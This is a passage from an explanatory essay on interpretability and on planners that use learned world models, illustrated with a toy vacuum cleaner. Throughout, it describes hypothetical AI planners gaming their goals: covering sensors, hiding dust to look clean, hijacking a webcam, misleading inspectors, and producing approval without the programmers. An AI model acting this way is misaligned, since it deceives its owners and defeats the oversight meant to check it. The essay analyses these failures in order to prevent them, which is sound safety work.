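The condition for a *causal* world model is closer to what a programmer needs. Let k pick out one aspect of the output, and let q predict that aspect from the simplified description. The model is causal if, for an internal state z,

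k(f₂(z)) = q(g(z))

The unit that tracked favourable reviews in Radford's network roughly meets this condition. The network wrote negative reviews when the researchers held the unit at zero and positive ones when they held it at one. The unit did not determine which character came next, so it explains only one aspect of the output. If g(z) determined the whole output, the model would be *causally complete*. Li and colleagues do not expect anyone to find such a model in a system like ChatGPT. For general-purpose systems, they hope at most for *local* world models, which hold only for some states of the world.

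They deliberately leave the effects of actions out of their definition. A network meets it by representing the present state of the floor, even if it contains nothing about what would happen after sucking or moving. They describe their criteria as relatively weak and say that extending the definition to cover states, actions and results together would be important. A planner needs the effects of actions because it has to compare the states its actions would lead to.

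### Used but not editable

Even if a network uses the copy of a concept that a probe reads, editing that copy may not change every prediction that depends on the concept. Suppose the network now uses both copies of "dirty", h₁ to predict the next sensor reading and h₂ to predict how much battery the next action will take. Deleting h₁ changes the sensor predictions, so the network does use it. But if the programmer sets only h₁ to "clean", the network predicts a clean reading and still predicts the battery drain of sucking up dirt. To change both predictions, the programmer has to find and change both copies. Li and colleagues note that this may be common in transformers, whose layers all read from and write to a shared state. An effective edit may need changes at several layers even when a probe can read the concept at one.

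An *interchange intervention*, the method that He and colleagues used on their parity networks, tests an edit against what the concept requires. It avoids made-up values by taking the new value from another real run. For the vacuum cleaner, it might go like this:

1. Run the network on a *base* input. The machine has cleaned the left square and moved right, and the proposed next action is "left". The network predicts a clean reading.
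2. Run it on a *source* input. The machine has seen dirt on the left and moved right without sucking, and the proposed action is "suck". The network again predicts a clean reading, this time for the right square.
3. Take the part of the source run's internal state that is supposed to hold "the left square is dirty", and write it over the same part of the base run's state. Leave everything else alone.
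4. Let the network finish the base run from this mixed state.
5. Make the same change in the hand-written program. With `dirty[left]` set to True, moving left gives a dirty reading, so the transplant succeeds if the network now predicts dirt.

With these inputs, both runs predict a clean reading when left alone, and only the right transplant should produce "dirt". If the source run had itself predicted dirt, the programmer could have passed the test by copying over the entire internal state, which would repeat the source run. Some pairs of inputs should also agree about the left square, to check that the transplant then leaves the prediction unchanged. The share of pairs for which the transplant gives the expected prediction is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

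A concept often shares units with other information. In the linear twin, for example, the amount of dirt was half the difference between two units. In such cases, programmers need an invertible function φ, called an *alignment map*, that re-expresses the internal state h so that the concept has its own coordinates. They compute φ(h) for both runs, swap the coordinates for the concept, and apply φ⁻¹ to convert the result back to an ordinary internal state.

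*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two answers. Researchers could not find sets of units that held these two answers, but they found both after rotating the space of a hidden layer.

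*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even perfect agreement between a network and an algorithm under matching interventions doesn't show where in the network each variable is. Someone who wants to attach a goal to "dirty" has to know where it is, so the test should assign each variable a separate part of the re-expressed state.

### Can any network implement any algorithm?

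Researchers usually find φ by training it to make the transplants succeed, and a powerful enough φ could do the concept's work just as a powerful probe can. Sutter and colleagues proved in their 2025 paper how far this goes. Under five assumptions, for any network and any algorithm for the same task, there is some φ that makes every transplant between real runs come out as the algorithm requires. The assumptions are mild enough to hold at least approximately for many networks:

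- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
- No layer gives two inputs the same internal state.
- At every layer, each possible output has some internal state that leads to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The result is possible because every input has its own internal state. A complicated φ can therefore identify the input from its state and assign whatever value the algorithm's variable should have. A transplant then creates a combination that no single input produces, and φ can be built to map this combination back to an internal state that happens to give the required output. In effect, φ is a lookup table, and all it needs from the network is distinct states and a way to reach each output.

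The experiments went further than the theorem, because some of the networks could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences in which the model must work out which of two people received something. The supposed algorithm had one variable, for the order of the two names. With a flexible non-linear φ, transplants reached 100% accuracy in models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task only around step 3,000 of training, but an eight-layer φ gave nearly perfect results at every step.

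The theorem guarantees that some φ exists, but not that anyone can train it. On the task of comparing two pairs, one proposed algorithm copied its first input into a variable, and even the non-linear maps scored only about 50% for it. The researchers suspect that those maps were too small.

One reply is to allow only linear maps. In the language-model experiments, the linear map's score rose roughly as the model's ability did, as one would hope if the method detects something real. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify preferring linear maps, which would miss any concept that a network stores non-linearly.

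It doesn't rule out false positives either. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show how a linear map can join two unrelated directions. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's network has a number a that is 1 when the room light is on and −1 when it is off, and no later layer reads it. Another number, s, controls the prediction: the network predicts dirt if s is above zero. In every test the floor is clean and s is −0.5, with the light on or off. A programmer now re-expresses the two numbers as their sum and difference, and transplants the sum from a run with the light on:

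| | a | s | a + s | a − s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: light off | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Source: light on | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Base with the source's sum | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

In the mixed run, s has risen to 0.5 and the network predicts dirt. The map itself transferred the difference in a to s, which makes it look as if the network infers dirt from the light. When someone actually turns the light on, the network still predicts a clean floor.

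An ordinary run exposes the mistake in this example, but it can't when the network's normal behaviour already fits the false explanation. *Parasite Features* gives a likely case from Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. If the model had a variable for whether the ones digits carry, transplanting "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, the researchers found a pair of directions in which such transplants worked well. Yet when they deleted both directions, the model still added with 98.8% accuracy, compared with about 99.1% after deleting random pairs.

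The carry directions seem to be editable even though the network doesn't use them, so a successful edit doesn't show that the network uses a direction. The evidence isn't conclusive. The researchers note that networks sometimes compensate for a deleted part, and deleting the carry directions caused a slightly larger drop than random deletions did. They also concede that it is hard to say exactly when two directions in a network count as unrelated. They describe a similar earlier dispute, in which Makelov and colleagues argued in 2024 that transplants can mislead by exploiting directions that the rest of the network ignores, and Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may also lie partly along such directions.

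Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm, in a minimal sense, whenever some unrestricted map φ gives full control over the algorithm's variables, but they deny that every such φ explains what the network does. Researchers see only a small sample of a network's behaviour and want to predict the rest, including what it will do after more training. A lookup table fitted to the observed inputs doesn't help them do this. For Geiger and colleagues, a good explanation relies on parts of the state that are "native to how the system works", so that new inputs lead to the right values without a new map.

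For a programmer building a planner, this reply is more useful than a ban on non-linear maps. It also turns the objection into a practical test, because they can check whether φ still works on inputs that weren't used to find it.

### Editable but not dependable

Sutter and colleagues ran a test of this kind. They trained φ on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with entirely different names, and the transplants mostly failed. When the training and test sentences drew on the same names, the same method had given nearly perfect results on sentences not used in training. A programmer who held back a random tenth of the data for testing would have seen a nearly perfect score and concluded that the variable was real.

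To test whether a concept is dependable, programmers should therefore hold back whole kinds of situation. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a child who can tell whether two pairs, one of shapes and one of faces, show the same relation. If the child is comparing relations, the ability should carry over to pairs of arrows, and if it doesn't, the child's concept of sameness was narrower than it looked. They also cite Huang and colleagues, who found that variables located with linear maps helped predict whether language models would answer correctly on altered versions of a task, such as one that gave prices in a different currency.

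The network's mistakes are also useful evidence, because a representation, as Geiger and colleagues use the term, must be able to misrepresent as well as carry information that the system uses. If a cat brings mud onto the left square after the vacuum cleaner has left it, the network should still treat that square as clean and make a wrong prediction as a result. A programmer who finds this mistake in the supposed "dirty" variable, and corrects the prediction by editing the variable, has better evidence that it represents dirt than many more correct readings would give.

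The programmer can also use unusual cases to separate "dirty" from "the sensor will report dirt". Suppose the machine has detected dirt on the left, and then its sensor jams and reports every square as clean. The machine has not sucked, so the dirt is still there. If the probe switches to "clean" once the network has learned to predict the jammed readings, it was probably tracking the sensor's reports. If it stays on "dirty", it may be tracking the dirt itself, as the programmer wanted. Ordinary test data would not settle this unless it included readings from a jammed sensor.

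Planning adds another difficulty because programmers normally fit a probe to internal states that the network has computed from real observations, while a planner reads states that the model has computed from its own earlier predictions, perhaps twenty steps ahead. Small errors can build up and produce states unlike those used to fit the probe. Programmers can check for this wherever they have recorded a long series of actions. They start the model at the beginning of the series, feed it the recorded actions without any further observations, and compare the probe's reading at each step with what really happened to the floor. This check covers only series of actions that someone has already tried, and a planner searches through many others.

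## Why a planner needs more than accurate predictions

Someone who only wants forecasts can leave a model's internal state alone. The argument that a planner usually needs access to that state has six steps:

1. Many goals concern the world and not the readings of a sensor.
2. A planner maximises whatever its goal function scores.
3. In a learned model, only the inputs and outputs have meanings that the designers fixed in advance.
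4. Different states of the world can produce the same outputs.
5. A goal about the world therefore needs a dependable reading of the model's internal state.
6. Search favours plans on which that reading is wrong.

If the first five steps hold, a planner with a perfect forecaster can still pursue the wrong goal. Because of the sixth, a probe that does well on ordinary test data may not be good enough either. Most of the steps need some qualification.

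### Goals about the floor and goals about the sensor

Programmers can write a goal about sensor readings for any model that predicts them. For the two-square vacuum cleaner, the goal function might give a point for each "clean" reading. With the same start, discount and three actions as in the earlier example, two plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Readings | Score from readings | Score from the floor |
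|---|---|---|---|
| suck, suck, suck | clean, clean, clean | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| suck, right, suck | clean, dirty, clean | 1.81 | 3.52 |

The planner therefore sucks three times in the left square and never visits the one on the right, even though its predictions are perfect and its sensor works.

The programmer can solve this problem with a goal that gives the machine a point for each square whose latest reading was "clean". The plan "suck, right, suck" then scores 3.52 again, the highest score. But the programmer has now written a small model of dirt by hand, which assumes that clean squares stay clean and that the sensor works. If the machine could also cover its sensor, making every later reading "clean", then covering it, moving right and staying there would score 4.42, more than any plan that involves only cleaning.

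Goals about readings have one large advantage, which is that the set of possible readings stays the same however the model describes the world. De Blanc (2011) acknowledges this in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* but still finds such goals unsatisfactory, because an agent's builders care about changes in its environment. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

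Some goals are about observations themselves, such as adjusting a screen until a camera image matches a given picture. In other cases, a reading is a good enough substitute because the machine can't change it without changing the thing it measures. A thermostat that can only switch a boiler on and off can't warm its thermometer while leaving the room cold. Whether a goal about readings is safe therefore depends on the available actions as well as the goal, and the danger grows as a planner gains more ways to affect its sensors.

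The second step follows from the planner's instruction to choose the policy with the highest expected score. The model may correctly predict that the owner will find dirt on the right square and be annoyed, but this does not affect the choice unless the goal function gives annoyance a score. Real planners examine only some of the possible plans, so they may miss the highest-scoring one, which matters for the sixth step.

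### Diamonds and webcams

Programmers could still easily write goals about the world if they knew what the numbers inside a learned model stood for. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, uses an imaginary agent called AIXI to show why they might not know this. Marcus Hutter devised AIXI as an ideal of planning with unlimited computing power. It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards in response to its actions. It gives the most weight to short programs that have predicted well so far, and chooses its actions based on the rewards these programs predict.

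*Ontology identification problem*, an article on the technical explanation website Arbital, describes the case where someone wants AIXI to make as much diamond as possible. It uses diamond because the definition is short: carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. If AIXI has a webcam, each program predicts the bits that will arrive from it, and the programmer knows what those bits mean. The best program may even contain a model of the world that is accurate down to the atom, but the programmer doesn't know the model's format or where in it to count the diamonds.

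A general rule for counting diamonds would have to work on every program that predicts well, however strange. In the article's most extreme example, the program simulates a universe in which an advanced civilisation evolves and has a reason to predict AIXI's webcam. The goal function would have to find the civilisation and decode its thoughts, which would help only if the civilisation had already worked out how much diamond there was in the world outside. A goal of seeing pictures of diamonds is much easier to specify, but AIXI could satisfy it by building a device that takes over the webcam and displays such pictures.

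AIXI makes the problem look harder than it is, because engineers don't choose their models from all possible programs. They design the architecture, and they could restrict learning to models written in a readable form. They can also add an output whose meaning they know from the start. For example, if inspectors regularly lift the doormat and record whether there is dust beneath it, a network can learn to predict their records. But this output predicts only what the inspectors will write down, so a planner that can mislead them would have another way to score well without cleaning.

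The third step also concerns only what designers know in advance. They may later discover what an internal number means, as Radford and colleagues did with the unit that tracked favourable reviews. De Blanc makes a similarly limited claim: programmers who assign scores to states by hand have to understand the ontology, and they typically do if they designed it, but may not if an agent learned it.

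### When the readings can't tell two floors apart

Give the vacuum cleaner a new action that pushes dust under the mat. Its camera then sees the same spotless floor whether the machine has removed the dust or hidden it. Let ω₁ be the course of events in which it removes the dust, ω₂ the one in which it hides the dust, and o(ω) everything it senses along the way. If o(ω₁) = o(ω₂), then for every goal function V over readings

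V(o(ω₁)) = V(o(ω₂))

The owner wants removal to score higher, but no choice of V can do this, however accurate the predictions are. A scale under the mat would separate these two cases, since o would then include the weight. Extra sensors help whenever somebody has thought of the case beforehand, but a planner with many actions may find one that nobody did.

However, if nothing the machine ever sensed depended on the dust under the mat, its internal state may contain no information about the dust, as with the parcel robot's vase. The fifth step is most useful for facts that affected some of the training data but would not show up if the planner carried out its plan. For example, people may sometimes have lifted the mat while the machine was recording. Representing hidden dust would then help the model predict the recordings, but the planner could still choose a plan in which the mat stays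 down.

The claim that a planner needs more than accurate predictions may be too strong. Paul Christiano has objected that programmers can define goals through perceptions and human behaviour without identifying anything in the model's ontology. They could also avoid the learned ontology by planning with a person's description of the world, although this has a drawback.

### Three ways to plan for a person

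Jessica Taylor, who also worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared three planning algorithms for a system that acts on someone else's behalf. Write Ω_H for the person's ontology and U_H for their goal function, which scores courses of events described in Ω_H. The system has its own learned ontology, Ω_AI. Suppose it has already inferred Ω_H, U_H and a model of how the person behaves. It could then:

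- imitate the person, by predicting what they would do and doing it
- plan in the human ontology, by searching for the policy that scores best according to U_H and the person's own predictions
- plan in its own ontology, by using its own predictions and translating them so that U_H can score them

Imitation needs no goal function at all, but it gives a machine that cleans about as well as its owner, including the owner's mistakes.

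Planning in the human ontology uses the machine's greater ability to search. Taylor's example is a logic puzzle that asks which statements must be true for a long formula to hold. A person may never find an answer, but the machine can find one that the person can check. Planning this way does not use the machine's better predictions, however. If the learned model predicts that a floor spray will strip the varnish within a month, but the owner doesn't know this, the planner will still use the spray. The problem is worse with very new technology, because the person's model may not predict that it does anything.

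Only the last algorithm uses everything the machine has learned. It requires an *ontology map*, φ, which takes a course of events described in the model's ontology and gives a probability for each way of describing it in the human one. (This is a different function from the alignment map in interchange interventions, which has the same symbol.) The machine's goal function is then

U_AI(ω) = E[U_H(φ(ω))]

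To compute U_AI, the planner translates the predicted course of events into human terms, scores each possible translation, and averages the scores, weighted by probability. If the goal gives 1 for "clean" and 0 for "dirty", U_AI is the probability that φ assigns to "clean".

Taylor took the idea of the map from de Blanc, who built one for a very small case. An agent believes that it is in a corridor with four places, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five places. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. De Blanc looked for a map φ from the five-place model to the four-place one, and a map ψ in the other direction, that would let each model stand in for the other. For each action, let T₀ be the table of transition probabilities in the four-place model and T₁ the table in the five-place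 model. A good pair of maps makes

T₁ ≈ ψT₀φ

This means translating a place into the old model, predicting the result of the action there, and translating back should give the same prediction as the new model. He asked for the same in reverse, and for the two models to give the same predictions of what the agent would see.

A program adjusted both maps, starting from random values, to reduce the total disagreement. In the best of ten runs, φ sent each end of the long corridor to the matching end of the short one. It sent the middle place to the short corridor's second or third place, each with a probability of about one half. The right end therefore scored 1 and every other place 0, as they should. If the goal had been to stand in the second place from the left, the middle of the long corridor would have scored about 0.5.

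This worked without anyone labelling the places, because the structure of the corridor was enough to match them up. But both models were small tables with the same actions and sensor readings. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies. Nobody has the human ontology for kitchens as such a table either, so people would probably have to fit φ to examples.

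### How a planner finds the errors in the map

Suppose someone has fitted φ to photographs of floors that people labelled "clean" or "dirty". When the vacuum cleaner removes dust, it leaves faint streaks, and φ calls the result "clean" with probability 0.95. When the machine hides the dust under the mat, the visible floor has no streaks, and φ says 0.97. With a score of 1 for a clean floor and 0 for a dirty one, the planner compares

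U_AI(remove) = 0.95
U_AI(hide) = 0.97

and hides the dust. The true scores are 1 and 0. The map may have been right about every floor in the test photographs, because nobody had hidden any dust in them. It also barely prefers the wrong plan, but a planner that takes the highest score acts on a difference of 0.02 just as it would on a difference of 0.9.

The example might suggest that only a perfect map will do, which is not so. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, explains in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) that a goal function which is approximately right everywhere does little harm. Let U(π) be the true score of plan π and Û(π) the score that the planner sees, and suppose that they never differ by more than ε. Let π̂ be the plan with the highest Û and π* the plan with the highest U. Then

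U(π̂) ≥ Û(π̂) − ε ≥ Û(π*) − ε ≥ U(π*) − 2ε

The first and last inequalities hold because the two scores are within ε of each other, and the middle one holds because the planner preferred π̂. So the planner's choice is at most 2ε worse than the best plan. If φ were never wrong by more than 0.05, the owner would lose at most 0.1. In the dust example, φ is wrong by 0.05 about removal but by 0.97 about hiding, and the error about hiding causes the owner's loss.

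The sixth step should therefore be that search favours plans with large errors that make them look better than they are. Wentworth illustrates this with the story of a Soviet factory that planners judged by the number of nails it made. The factory made tiny, useless nails, and when planners judged it by weight instead, it made big lumps of metal. Both measures were reasonable for a factory making ordinary nails, but neither was even approximately right for what the factory made once it had a reason to exploit them.

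Some definitions do hold up under this kind of pressure, and Wentworth takes an example from information theory. An engineer wants a device's radio noise to reveal nothing about a secret signal s, and checks that the two have zero correlation. But suppose that s is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the noise is s². The correlation is zero, yet an eavesdropper can always tell whether s is 0. Mutual information measures everything that one signal reveals about another. Here it is about 0.92 bits, so checking it would have revealed the leak. If it were zero, no method could extract any information about s from the noise. Nobody has a comparable definition of a clean floor, let alone of most other things people care about.

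### One success in ten thousand

Good plans may also be so rare that even an accurate reading mostly accepts bad ones. Suppose a planner considers 1,000,000 plans for some difficult task, and 100 of them would succeed. A detector reads the predicted internal states and decides which plans succeed. It never misses a success, and it wrongly passes only 1% of failures:

| | Plans | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
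| Would succeed | 100 | 100 |
| Would fail | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,099 |

The detector is right about 99% of all plans, but only about 1% of those it accepts are real successes. For half the accepted plans to be real successes, programmers would have to reduce the rate of false passes to about one in 10,000, and for nine-tenths, they would have to reduce it to about one in 90,000.

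These figures describe a plan chosen at random from the accepted ones. A planner that picks the highest-scoring plan could do better if real successes usually score higher than false ones, or worse if the plans the detector wrongly accepts get very high scores, as hiding the dust did.

Taylor concludes that the ontology map φ would have to be very powerful and reliable, for two reasons. First, it has to translate abstract concepts. If a machine manipulates its owner, φ should indicate that the owner has lost some autonomy, which is much harder than recognising diamond. This is partly because a concept like autonomy depends on human values, so a model that learns only to predict may not need it.

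Her second reason is that the planner searches over courses of events in the model's ontology, so the map φ has to work on nearly all of them. A single course of events that φ translates into a good one, but that people would reject after thinking about it, may be enough to ruin the plan. This happens only if the planner finds that course of events, which a weaker search might never do, and no honest plan scores higher.

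More labelled examples may not solve the problem. People change their concepts when they meet a sufficiently new situation, and *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values* argues that how they change them depends on their values. If the machine sealed all the dust beneath a hard, transparent coating, someone with a dust allergy might call the floor clean, while someone who cares how the boards look might not. Thousands of correctly labelled photographs of ordinary floors would not settle which answer φ should give to this owner.

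### Limiting the search and asking people

If the danger comes from strong search, one response is to search less. Suppose that one plan in 100,000 is a failing plan to which the map mistakenly gives the highest score, and that such errors are independent. A planner that examines 100 plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding one, while a planner that examines a million is almost certain to. But in the base-rate example, examining only 100 plans gives the planner just a 1% chance of finding one that really succeeds.

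Limiting a planner to certain kinds of plan can work better than limiting how many plans it considers. Suppose the planner considers only 1,000 familiar ways of cleaning a floor, and 900 of them work. The same detector, with the same 1% rate of false passes, accepts the 900 successes and about one failure. But such a planner will not invent a new way to clean, and for hard problems, finding new methods may be why people wanted a planner.

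Accepting any plan with a good enough score, instead of looking for the best, does not help much. With a threshold of 0.9, removing the dust and hiding it both qualify, and a planner that chose between them at random would hide it half the time.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes two main technical obstacles. One is choosing the right objective, and the other is designing systems that avoid unintended consequences even when the objective doesn't quite match what the designers meant. On this view, work on the map φ and work on safer kinds of search complement each other, since a more cautious planner can tolerate a worse map.

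One cautious method uses several candidate maps and judges each plan by its lowest score. Suppose a second map has learned from the weight of dust that the machine collects:

| | Map from photographs | Map from weight | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the dust | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Hide the dust | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The planner now removes the dust. Taylor considers a version of this rule in which a plan must score at least as well as shutting down on every candidate goal function, and thinks some variant may work. The rule fails if every candidate contains the same mistake. If there are very many candidates, every action may score worse than shutting down on at least one of them, and the machine will then stay in its dock.

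The machine could also refer uncertain cases to a person. Arbital recommends this over maximising an average across the possible meanings, especially when those meanings call for different plans. In the base-rate example, someone who checked the accepted plans in random order would need to look at about 100, on average, to find the first real success. That could take an afternoon if each check took a minute or two and the person could recognise a success.

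It is less certain that the machine would ask at the right moment. The map from photographs is 97% confident about the hidden dust, so a machine that asks only about doubtful translations would never ask about it. It would be better to ask when the two maps disagree, but that requires someone to have built the second map.

The person also has to understand what they are approving. Taylor points out that people could examine a plan by predicting its results in their own ontology, but they would then miss anything they don't know about. They could instead read the machine's predictions after φ has translated them into human terms. This could expose a mistake in the goal function, but if φ translates hidden dust as "clean", the translated predictions will also describe the floor as clean.

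Deciding whom to ask is also difficult. Arbital notes that a machine told to consult its programmers has to identify them in its own model, so "programmer" becomes another concept that someone has to locate. Sending every question to a fixed terminal avoids this. But if the planner then gets its score from the answers that appear there, its goal is again about a reading, and it may find ways to produce a "yes" without the programmers.

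### What programmers could do with access

If the programmers have accessible concepts for dirt and for the vase, the most direct use of them is to write goals. If d(h) gives the number of dirty squares in a predicted internal state h, a goal function for the two-square world can add up 2 − d(h) over the predicted states, with the usual discount. An owner who later cares only about the left square can change the goal without retraining the model, much as the programmer of the hand-written model could.

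They could also forbid an outcome, whatever the goal happens to be. For example, the planner might have to maximise E[U(ω) | π] among those policies for which

P(vase broken | π) ≤ 0.001

Here, a reading that misses a broken vase is worse than one that gives a false alarm, because a false alarm only makes the planner discard a harmless plan. If the quickest way to deliver a parcel goes past the vase, the planner will tend to choose quick routes on which the reading does not detect the damage. The reading behind a ban therefore has to stay reliable when the planner searches over plans, just as the reading behind a goal does.

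A check for side effects requires less. The programmers run the model twice, once with the proposed plan and once with the machine staying in its dock, and list every accessible concept whose value differs. The list might show that the floor has gone from dirty to clean and that there is now dust under the mat, and the owner can reject the plan because of the dust. Even if the programmers can access only a few concepts, the check can still expose a bad plan. However, it misses any effect that no accessible concept represents. It also becomes less reliable if the planner keeps proposing new plans until one passes, because this selects for plans that pass the check, including harmful ones it misses, even if no one wrote the check into the planner's goal function.

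The natural abstractions agenda aims for the most ambitious use, which is to redirect a search that a trained system already performs. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth hopes that researchers will learn enough about abstraction to translate reliably between a network's concepts and human ones, and then look through the network's concepts for a good target for that search. He thinks researchers make this harder when they decide in advance that concepts must correspond to single units or to directions in the internal state, because the natural divisions depend on the network and its training environment, and researchers have to discover them.

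Redirection also needs a search that works for more than one goal, and training may not produce one. If a chess engine built to win had to keep as many pawns as possible instead, its search code would still run, but its stored endgame results would be useless and its quick estimates of which moves are promising would favour the wrong ones. A trained network may depend much more on such shortcuts than on search, so changing its target might leave most of its behaviour unchanged.

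Thane Ruthenis argues in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* that programmers might not have to understand the search at all. He imagines tools that let people read and edit an AI's model of the world completely, while its plans and goals remain opaque, and describes three routes from there:

- Train the existing AI further, with a target defined in terms of the model's concepts. This can use everything the AI has learned, but it may also preserve unwanted goals that the AI has already formed.
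- Keep the model, discard the rest, and train a new policy on it. The new policy would have the intended target from the beginning.
- Write a search procedure by hand and run it over the model. This gives programmers the most control, because they know how the planner works and can build safeguards into it.

The last two routes separate the model from the system that gathered its knowledge, so the model may stop improving. Ruthenis expects that programmers could add a way for it to keep learning. Even if programmers read every concept correctly, a new planner might still run into the weakness that Jinke He found in MuZero's model, which struggled to evaluate unfamiliar policies.

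All three routes also assume that the model keeps its knowledge in a consistent form that one set of tools can read. Ruthenis expects very capable systems to do this, because a planner has to combine facts from many subjects, but he concedes that the evidence from current models is mixed. In one experiment, researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then wrote about the tower as if it stood in Rome, but did not mention the tower when it wrote about Rome. If a planner's model stored facts this way, a goal function might read the edited fact in one context and the old one in another.

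## Planning from predictions or from the model's own answers

The owner of the vacuum cleaner wants a machine that chooses plans they would approve of. A system could learn to predict approval directly from records of past plans and the owner's verdicts on them, so nobody would have to find the concept "dirty" in its internal state. Paul Christiano argued for a view like this in the comments on *a sketch of a value learning sovereign*, Jessica Taylor's post comparing her three planning algorithms.

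### What Taylor conceded

Taylor was worried about concepts like human autonomy, which a model might never learn. She accepted that a good learner would predict that people turn down plans that take control away from them. But she thought a system that used the model's internal representation, and not just its predictions, would still have a problem. Christiano replied that her system used the representation only to predict what people would prefer among the results of unfamiliar plans. He wrote that it would be cleaner to discuss *transfer*, which is whether a system that predicts people's judgements correctly in familiar situations also does so in new ones. Taylor agreed. She said that a system that had failed to learn about autonomy would make bad predictions, and that she had been confused to think the problem arose only with internal representations.

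Let J(π) be the owner's judgement of plan π, and Ĵ(π) a system's prediction of that judgement. If Ĵ is close to J for every plan the planner considers, the planner will choose well whatever happens inside the network, because small errors in a goal function do little harm. Programmers therefore need accessible concepts only if these make Ĵ more accurate or help them find where it is wrong.

But "the owner's judgement" can mean two things. The owner may judge a plan by what they see afterwards, or by what they would think if they knew everything that had happened:

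| Plan | Verdict on what the owner sees | Verdict if the owner knew everything |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the dust | 1 | 1 |
| Hide the dust under the mat | 1 | 0 |
| Leave the dust | 0 | 0 |

The middle column contains the recorded verdicts. A system that learns from them will correctly predict that the owner approves of hidden dust. This prediction is wrong only for the verdicts in the last column, which nobody has recorded.

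The owner can narrow this gap by inspecting. If they lift the mat after one run in twenty, chosen at random, a machine that hides dust on 100 runs has about a 0.6% chance of never being caught. A system can then learn to predict the owner's verdict after an inspection. This works for anything someone thinks to inspect and knows how to interpret. For everything else, transfer is hard to test, because programmers usually test it on labelled situations they have held back, and nobody can label these situations.

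Christiano was pessimistic about transfer. He expected Taylor to find mostly bad news if she asked which concepts carry over to very different situations, but he thought researchers should study that question directly. Taylor still saw some use for work on ontologies, for example in building a machine for a concrete physical task, which doesn't require a full account of human preferences.

### Planning on what people expect

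After the exchange, Taylor became more interested in approaches that avoid translating between ontologies. The most promising one she could think of was a variation on planning in the human ontology, where the machine searches for the plan that a person would expect to turn out best. She wanted the planner to account for the machine's predictions where they differed from the person's, but not for its internal representation.

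Without such an adjustment, the planner is limited by what people can foresee, as with the floor spray that strips the varnish. Christiano thought this method and imitation would both work well only if people could develop a model of the world as good as the machine's, but he was still much more optimistic about both methods than about an ontology map.

One possible adjustment is to show the owner the readings the machine predicts. A predicted photograph of the floor a month later would reveal the missing varnish, so the owner could reject the spray. The photograph would not reveal the dust under the mat, so the owner would still approve that plan because of a false belief.

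A judgment based on a false belief can still be useful if we know what the belief was. Lang and Forré (2025) develop this idea mathematically in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They start from an experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the viewers thought it had grasped the ball and rated it highly. A system that took the viewers' beliefs into account could learn from these ratings that people like grasping, while one that ignored those beliefs would learn that people like hands in front of balls.

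Let λ(ω) be a list of numbers that gives how strongly each feature people care about is present in the course of events ω. When a person sees an observation o, let b(o) be the corresponding list of how strongly they *believe* each feature to be present. A third list, r, gives the value they place on each feature. Then

true score: G(ω) = λ(ω) · r
feedback: F(o) = b(o) · r

The system knows the feedback and wants the true score. Lang and Forré give an example in which a person evaluates computer code that an AI has written, and only four features matter. Suppose the person's feedback on four pieces of code is as follows:

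| Code | Believed vulnerability | Believed syntax errors | Believed simplicity | Believed validity | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Code D does contain a security vulnerability, but the person has missed it. From D's feedback, the system can infer that validity is worth 3. Simplicity must then be worth 1 and syntax errors −2, which also fits the feedback on C. The system learns nothing about how the person values vulnerabilities, because the feedback would be the same whether they hated or loved them.

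The person then sees a fifth piece of code, E, which is valid but has a vulnerability that they notice. They give it −2. Since validity is worth 3, a vulnerability must be worth −5. The system can now calculate that D deserves 3 − 5 = −2 instead of the 3 it received, even though the person still hasn't noticed its vulnerability.

In general, the feedback determines the true score of every course of events if each possible λ(ω) is a weighted sum of the beliefs b(o) about the observations shown. If nothing else is known about r, this condition is also necessary. So people don't have to spot every vulnerability, provided that they recognise some and the system has accurate information about which ones they missed.

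That last requirement is hard to meet, because the system needs λ(D) to correct D's score, and so it must already know that D has a vulnerability. A belief model can remove the ambiguity about what people value, but the system needs another way to find out what is in the code. Lang and Forré also assume that the value of a course of events is a weighted sum of its features, and they have not tested the method on real evaluators.

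They relax the assumption that the system knows exactly how a person thinks. A substitute belief model is good enough if it can represent every pair of true scores and feedback that the real one can, and if the feedback leaves no ambiguity in the substitute. They suggest building one from a large pretrained model, and are optimistic partly because of research that maps the internal states of language models linearly to features people can interpret. A method that began with human judgements may therefore depend on a model's internal state.

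### Knowledge that a model does not report

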